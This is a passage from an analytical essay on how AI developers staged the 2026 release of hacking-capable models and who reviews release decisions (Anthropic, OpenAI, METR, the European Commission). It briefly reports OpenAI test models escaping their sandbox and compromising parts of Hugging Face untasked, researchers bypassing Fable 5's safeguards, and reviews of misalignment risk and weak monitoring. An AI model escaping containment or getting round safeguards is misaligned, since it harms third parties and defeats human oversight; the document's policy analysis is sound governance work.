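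On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to defenders it had selected. The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. They sent requests to the model through hosted services but never received its weights. Anthropic did not plan to release this version to the public. It first wanted to develop safeguards against misuse and try them on a less dangerous model.

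In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the group was growing by about 150 organizations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also admitted.

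Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 400, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser. That was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. Outside security firms, and in a few cases its own staff, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated most serious. They confirmed 91% as real, though only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws by then, and the projects had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

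The strictest phase lasted nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but separate AI systems screened for requests about hacking and redirected them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards removed. At first, only Glasswing partners could use it.

Access to the less restricted form then widened gradually. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the model was available in the company's security product. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access that security teams could apply for. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company had released Mythos 5.2 by 10 November.

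### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI relied more on checking who its users were. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests from approved security workers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed its checks.

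OpenAI still set the conditions and ran the checks, even for governments. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). OpenAI also gave the model to British and American government institutes to test its abilities and safeguards.

OpenAI became more selective as its models improved. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only in a limited preview. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, initially to a select group of approved customers, and gave the model's hacking abilities the top rating on its own risk scale. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model developed working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model. The model also found 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla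 considered highly severe, and Mozilla soon began releasing fixes.

Both companies therefore staged their releases by recipient, but they accepted different risks. Anthropic's short list left out many people who had software to defend. OpenAI's approach reached more of them, but a larger programme gives attackers more chances to pass as defenders or steal someone's account.

### Strangers on the first day

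Although Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a short list, a small group on the chat service Discord gained access on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* explains that the group guessed the model's web address and got in through a contractor's systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for the contractor and that the group used information from an earlier data breach at another company.

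The group had reportedly been using the model for about two weeks, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

The intruders apparently did little harm, but the procedure did not prevent them from doing more. Hosted access lets a developer cut off intruders only if it detects them. The intruders needed only one contractor's account, so they could have gotten in even if none of the approved organizations was optimistic or careless about the model's dangers.

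### What a developer can take back

Downloaded weights are much harder to control than a stolen login. In 2022, for example, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights after 12 days, and that useful research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The leak ended the staged release before anyone could learn much from it.

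Developers that host a model can still withdraw access after release. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. Fortune reports that the commerce secretary confirmed the controls had been lifted, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

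According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the shutdown was the government's response to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the suspension was probably wrongful withholding. It led to a better safeguard against the researchers' technique, but the new safeguard also blocked more harmless requests.

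The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it to prevent further use, though users keep any attack code the model has already written, and a competitor may have used its answers to train another model. The developer may also notice misuse while it is happening. Anthropic keeps records of all requests to its strongest models for 30 days for this purpose.

Hosting a model can therefore increase t, which in the earlier formula for staging is the chance of noticing harm in time to stop the rest of the release. When people run downloaded weights on their own computers, the developer usually cannot see how they use them.

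Releasing smaller versions first reduces s, the first stage's share of the harm, because a weaker model can do less damage. The developer can still withhold the larger version, but can't recall the smaller one once people have downloaded it. Small versions may also be a poor guide to large ones. From its experience with Opus 4.6, Mozilla would have had little warning of how many more flaws Mythos Preview would find.

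Releasing a model in timed stages leaves a chance to stop only if something learned during the wait can change the decision. A repair deadline for a software flaw works partly because the flaw is published by default when the deadline passes. A dangerous model needs to be withheld by default, with each further stage waiting until the developer has shown that a stated condition is met. Anthropic came closer to this than OpenAI had with GPT-2 by making stronger safeguards a condition of general release, but it didn't publish a measurable standard for them.

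### How long the lead lasted

Restricting a model protects people only while attackers can't get something similar elsewhere. OpenAI's lead with GPT-2 lasted less than nine months, and Mythos Preview's lead over its closest rival was much shorter.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. No model had completed it before Mythos. On a set of shorter expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

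A difference of one success in ten attempts means very little, and later tests favoured Anthropic. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. The lead was therefore probably longer than 16 days, but its exact length is unknown.

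Open-weight models matter more for this question than hosted rivals, which usually have their own safeguards, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model.

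At that pace, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due between early October and early November 2026. AISI warned that its estimate might not apply to Mythos, because that model was such a large improvement over earlier ones. Moonshot AI released another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the end of that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed the same network attack once in ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. But it failed all 41 tasks that involved taking full control of a program, while the strongest models succeeded on about 20.

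| Restricted model | Others with similar ability | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Students at Brown University | Less than nine months |
| Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5, a hosted rival | Two weeks or somewhat more |
| Mythos Preview | Open-weight models | More than three months, and six or seven if the usual gap applied |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Not clear by early December | Unknown |

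The figures for Mythos Preview start from the public announcement. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks by then, so defenders had somewhat more time than the table shows.

Partners who could repair their own software used that time well, but the wider backlog was far too large to clear in it. As of 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws its models had found in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of them. Even if the projects had made all those repairs since April, they would need about four more years to finish at the same pace. The true backlog may be smaller, because some of the reports are probably false alarms and Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch, but a six-month lead is still plainly too short to clear it.

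By October, some people thought the danger had arrived. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) describes "Black October", a name that spread after a series of critical flaws, including PHP2Shell. The episode suggests that defenders were short of time even while the strongest models were restricted. It doesn't show that open models had caught up, since researchers in an OpenAI programme were among those who found the PHP flaws.

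### The developer still decides

The first stage of a release produces evidence, but the developer usually chooses who collects it and decides what it means. The evidence is worth much less if the testers share the developer's errors, which could easily happen when they are customers using the developer's own tools.

Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 shows how little outsiders can check. On 2 June the company wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of that kind, and called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release."

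There may be a good explanation. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a method that would defeat the safeguards completely, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. The last results may have arrived that week, or the earlier statement may have been out of date when it appeared. But the company set the standard, judged that it had met it and stood to earn money from the release.

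When each developer stages its releases separately, the most optimistic one can also still decide for everybody. In the simple model, suppose five developers could each release an AI system worth −1. If each gets one more independent estimate from a first stage, the chance that at least one wrongly releases its system falls from 58% to 34%. A majority vote among the five, without staging, would reduce it from 58% to 3.1%.

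A short lead makes this worse, because a developer that expects a rival to release something similar within weeks may decide that further caution will lose it customers without protecting anyone. The rival can reason the same way. Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview when GPT-5.5 came out, which counts in its favour, but by June it was selling a successor to the general public.

### Publicity and power

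Critics suspected from the start that the restriction was partly advertising. Landymore, writing for the technology site Futurism, said Anthropic had "hyped" Mythos as too dangerous for the public. Soon after the launch, the security company VulnCheck searched public records of software flaws and found 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly credited Glasswing.

That count was fair at the time but a poor measure of what the model could do, because developers normally keep flaws secret until they have fixed them. By November, Anthropic's reports had led to 230 of these public records. AISI's tests and Mozilla's fixes are stronger evidence, since neither depends on Anthropic's description of its own model. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, had already concluded that the restriction was justified in his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude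 Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

The suspicion about motives could still be correct, because a company can attract customers by announcing a real danger. The publicity may also do harm, since OpenAI found that the attention given to GPT-2 led people to discuss how to misuse it.

The complaint about power is harder to answer, because for nine weeks a private company decided which banks, software makers and governments could search their systems with the best available tool. Everyone else had to wait while flaws in their software went unfixed. Tech Brew (2026) reported in a headline that a random Discord group had Mythos before the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

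Anthropic's main reply was to admit more organizations, and it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. OpenAI's reply was to make its tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse." Wider access spreads the benefit but brings back the risk that Anthropic was trying to avoid. Maintainers of widely used software have a good case for priority, because one repair by them protects millions of people who never use the model. Giving a large bank access before its smaller competitors is much harder to justify.

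*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, should decide who gets early access. This would also make the evidence more reliable, because testers might hesitate to report embarrassing results to a company that could cut off their access. The board would need to work quickly, because taking a month to agree on recipients could use up much of the lead that early access was meant to exploit.

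## Who reviews the decision to release an AI model

Each leading AI developer reviews its own releases under rules that it wrote and can change. No neutral board decides which models the public can use. Outsiders take part in reviews mostly when the developer invites them, although the European Commission has had legal powers to intervene since August 2026.

### How the companies decide

The details differ, but a leading company usually works through the same steps:

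1. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking well-defended systems, helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research.
2. They compare the results with thresholds that the company set in advance. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards.
3. They write a risk report or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.
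4. An internal body reviews the document and either advises or approves.
5. Senior executives make the final decision.

Outside evaluators sometimes test the model or read the document, but they don't vote on whether to release it. The published rules of three companies divide the power to decide as follows.

| Company and rules | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who can overrule a refusal |
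|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive can overrule the advisers, and the board can reverse the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A corporate governance body | The same body, which must find the safety case adequate | The framework names nobody |
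| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 versions) | Staff, sometimes with outside experts | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, indirectly, because it can replace the chief executive |

Companies keep changing these rules. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). According to the campaigner Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped earlier promises to slow down or stop if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company needed the new version for flexibility. Anthropic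 can still refuse to release a model, but it is less committed to doing so.

Letting a chief executive overrule a review board's refusals can make a harmful release more likely than having no board. Suppose a board of five independent judges reviews a model worth −1 in the simple model, and wrongly approves it 3.1% of the time. If the chief executive accepts every approval but overrules a refusal whenever his own estimate is positive, the model is released 18.5% of the time, compared with 15.9% if he decided alone. If he can reject what the board approves but can't overrule its refusals, the model is released only 0.5% of the time. However, a model worth +1 then stays unreleased 18.5% of the time.

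OpenAI's written rules are closer to the first arrangement, though a chief executive who ignored his advisers would have to explain the decision to the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can elect most of the company's directors, provides an additional check. The Trust may ask for an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

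Companies do sometimes refuse to release a model. In autumn 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is better evidence that the company's procedure can stop a release than a written policy would be. But a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November, so the refusal set OpenAI back only by weeks. It is harder to know whether a company would hold back a model that it couldn't quickly improve.

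### Review before release can start too late

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. During OpenAI's internal hacking tests, models with reduced safeguards escaped the systems meant to isolate them and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the incident to argue for stronger standards across the industry. A board that reviewed only the public launch would have met after the damage, much as the US biosecurity board received Fouchier's paper after he had announced his result in Malta.

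OpenAI has since added earlier checks. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to outsiders. It can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the higher "Critical" level needs them during development too. In September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

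Safety cases are supposed to show that those safeguards are good enough. Engineers already use them for aircraft and nuclear reactors, where they understand most of the ways the equipment can fail. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability can bring behaviour nobody has seen. A company can require a safety case without yet knowing how to write a good one, and its reviewers then have to decide how much weak evidence is enough.

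### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, so a company's judgment can be compared with an outsider's. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR (2026) also published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text, so the criticism apparently improved the report. It could not affect the release of Opus 4.6, which people were already using.

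Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company's argument rests on eight claims, including that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe and unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Claude, the company's own model, also reviews the argument in the report. Claude may notice gaps in the reasoning, but it is a poor substitute for an independent judge when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

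METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

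A yes-or-no poll on whether the risk was low would have counted two votes in favour, but the two judgments have different consequences for the next model. The argument that a model is safe because it can't do much damage gets weaker with every improvement in its abilities, while the argument that it is safe because its training and monitoring work might still hold. METR accepted the first argument for the July models and doubted the second, so its agreement should not make anyone much more confident about a stronger successor. Reviewers of any hazardous result should therefore record their reasons as well as their votes.

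### What the withheld examples changed

The METR reviewers could read parts of the August report that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Some of the withheld examples made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A hundred outside scientists voting independently on the public version could still have reached an overly optimistic collective judgment, because none of them would have seen those examples.

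METR also had limited information. The October review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so METR would have had little chance of finding a problem the company had overlooked. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and none of METR's conclusions changed during the company's checks.

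Suppose that, in the simple model, a company wrongly decides that an AI model worth −1 is safe to release, then asks one equally accurate outsider for a second opinion. The outsider will agree with the mistake 16% of the time if their errors are independent, and 39% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Nobody has measured the real correlation between METR's errors and Anthropic's, and METR's criticism suggests that it isn't extremely high. But an outsider who reads only what the company wrote will tend to catch errors of reasoning and miss errors in the evidence.

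METR had much better access for its next assessments, published on 5 November. It saw a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not its current ones.

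METR had better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the published report was less open because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That worry is legitimate if faster AI progress is itself dangerous, but the redactions also protect a commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each reason contributed. METR described the important redactions and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another reviewer who saw the same material might have reached different conclusions.

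### How independent an invited reviewer can be

On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company hardware and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Amodei had proposed embedding evaluators this way in September, comparing them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

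Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a bank regulator because Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

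The complaint that METR lacks authority is correct. It can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a release, and most of its reviews have come after the models were in use. The complaint about social ties is harder to assess. METR has repeatedly published criticism unwelcome to Anthropic, but friendships with the company's staff could still lead its evaluators to make the same errors as the staff, without anyone being dishonest. Embedding evaluators in the company makes their evidence less prone to the errors of an outsider reading a company report, but gives them more chances to absorb the company's assumptions.

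Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, would rely less on the evaluator's judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so outside investigators should produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists could judge whether the investigators were competent. She adds that outside scientists might accept a different trade-off between safety and speed, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from going faster.

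When an evaluator and a company share an error, publishing the evidence is probably the best remedy, because someone with different training can find the error. This works less well when the evidence is itself hazardous. In November, six weeks after Cotra made her argument, Anthropic redacted much of what critics would have needed. A second team of evaluators, chosen by someone other than the company and given the same private material, would partly solve this problem.

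### OpenAI's gpt-oss release

Review before release matters most for open weights because nobody can withdraw them afterward. In 2025, OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger of the two models had about 120 billion parameters.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced at the end of March 2025 that the company planned to release an open-weight model. In June he said it would arrive later in the summer than expected. On 11 July, a week before the planned release, he postponed it again to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

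Ordinary safety tests measure how a model behaves as its developer built it. They aren't enough for a model with open weights, because other people can change it after release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to estimate the worst case. They trained internal copies of a model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using expertise and computing power that most attackers would lack, and then compared these copies with other models.

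Even the retrained copies performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models at the time, which had not reached the company's High level in either subject. Compared with other developers' best open-weight models, they were at most slightly ahead in biology. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level.

OpenAI also asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticize its method. The reviewers read a draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and could question the paper's authors for an hour. According to OpenAI's model card, the document published with the release, they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. Among other changes, the researchers added a new biology test, updated an old one and gave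 the model better supporting software, so that it would be less likely to fail for reasons an attacker could fix.

This was a useful form of peer poll because it asked people with different specialities to look for specific faults before the decision was final. But the outsiders reviewed how OpenAI had measured the risk and did not vote on whether that risk was acceptable, and OpenAI decided which recommendations to follow. Declining three urgent ones doesn't prove carelessness, since some may have been impractical, but no independent person had to agree to it.

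The worst-case tests also estimated only what people could do with the model using the methods of summer 2025. Someone can combine the same weights with better methods in 2027, when OpenAI can no longer reverse the release. A margin of safety below the threshold therefore matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, which the company can test again.

The final delay lasted about three weeks. The retrained copies added little to what open models could already do, which is a stronger argument for the decision than the lack of any public record of a catastrophe involving gpt-oss. A typical model of that period might also have caused no catastrophe, so the lack of one doesn't prove that the tests were accurate.

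### When a rival publishes comparable weights

That argument depends on other developers' decisions. The day Altman announced the July delay, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, a predecessor of Kimi K3, which OpenAI later included in its comparison. OpenAI's extra caution could not stop people from getting comparable abilities by downloading Kimi.

The unilateralist's curse then applies between companies. In the simple model, there is a 58% chance that at least one of five independent developers publishes weights whose release has a value of −1. If one company adopts a perfect review that never approves a harmful model, the chance falls only to 50%, because the other four can still publish weights that attackers can download. If all five use separate boards of five people, it falls to about 15%.

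Once comparable weights are public, refusing to publish may be the wrong decision, since it withholds a useful model and prevents little harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows for this by letting the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. Mowshowitz notes that in the August report, Anthropic also weighed how much risk its models added to that from other developers, as well as the total risk from its own models.

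Judging only the added risk is reasonable for a single release, but it can lead to a bad result over many. If each new open model is 10% more dangerous than the last by some measure, ten releases raise the danger to 2.6 times its original level without anyone approving a large step. The developer who takes the first step also makes the second look safer, so the most optimistic reviewer can affect what more cautious ones approve later. A company could reduce this problem by comparing its model with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest rival model.

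A cautious company has the most influence while it is ahead. In hacking, that lead might last four to seven months, which is the gap AISI estimated between closed and open models. Others may also learn from the company's tests about a danger they hadn't considered.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practice spreads through a "Race to the Top." When people choose to work at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. This could well work among companies that compete for the same engineers, but it gives less reason for restraint to a developer in another country that wants to win users by publishing its weights.

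OpenAI now accepts that voluntary caution has limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes its argument that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI proposed that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before crossing agreed levels of ability, starting with how well people can monitor a model. It left open where the first level should be and how a company would pass the check, and optimistic and cautious developers would disagree on both points.

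### The European Commission's powers

The European Union regulates every developer that offers a general-purpose model in its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no comparable power to withdraw a model.

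Europe's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", including open-weight models. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Counting calculations has an advantage over asking developers whether their models are dangerous, because an optimist and a pessimist should get the same number. But the threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train dangerous abilities into smaller models, so the Commission can also designate models below it.

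A developer must assess its model and report to the Commission, but it does not need the Commission's approval to release the model. It can normally put the model on the market unless the Commission intervenes. This arrangement works better for hosted models than for open weights, because people can keep sharing downloaded copies after the Commission orders a withdrawal.

The law also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. An incident like the one at Hugging Face could fall within that exemption, even though it harmed another company. The Commission depends heavily on documents that developers write, so its officials could repeat the developers' mistakes. The Commission's power to run its own evaluations is valuable mainly for this reason.

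### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that US law require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, and that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He still considers a general pause both "infeasible and undesirable."

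A government reviewer with the power to block releases could largely remove selection bias between the companies it covers. If one board of five decides for all five developers, it has a 3.1% chance of wrongly approving the −1 model. If each company has its own board, the chance that at least one wrongly approves it is about 15%. Submitting four more models of the same kind doesn't raise the single board's chance of error much, because the same people would make the same judgment.

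Under the same arrangement, the government's mistakes would affect every developer. If its board wrongly rejected a useful model, no competitor could release a similar one. The US order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 19 days in June was probably an overreaction to weak evidence. A law that lets the government block releases therefore needs a quick appeal to people who didn't make the first decision, preferably people who can see the same private evidence.

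The wording of the government's power to block a model will matter as much as whether that power exists. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked earlier in the autumn, and Calvin complained that it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. If officials must prove that a catastrophe is likely, companies can release models by default, and the law adds little protection against risks that are hard to measure. Requiring companies to prove safety first would prevent release by default, but nobody yet knows how to write a fully convincing safety case.

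David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) had reported a similar argument from him about the alarm over AI in September. The concern about the plan's effects is reasonable whatever Amodei's motives are. A company with thousands of employees can afford audits and permanent evaluators more easily than a small one, and a ban on publishing certain weights would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

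Dave Karpf, who wants stronger regulation, shares some of the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the danger worse, but he objects to who would control the rules. He points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

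The charge of regulatory capture fits some of the proposals better than others. Overriding state laws while making it hard for the federal government to block a model would clearly help large developers. The waiting period would probably hurt Anthropic more than most developers, because its models already do much of its research. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by applying the strictest requirements only to the most capable models, paying reviewers from public funds, and barring companies from choosing their own reviewers.

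Sacks's alternative is less convincing. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was becoming a panic and that developers were responsible for making their products safe. Developers should be responsible, but if each judges its own model and nobody can stop a release, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. By December, some developers were asking for limits themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for them on the same day.

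A US law would still not cover developers outside its jurisdiction. If a single board governs four of the five companies in the example and the fifth follows its own estimate, the chance of wrongful release rises from 3.1% to 18.5%. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on AI safety while keeping US controls on chip exports. The controls may delay a foreign developer, but only an agreement could give that developer's government a reason to review the weights before publication.
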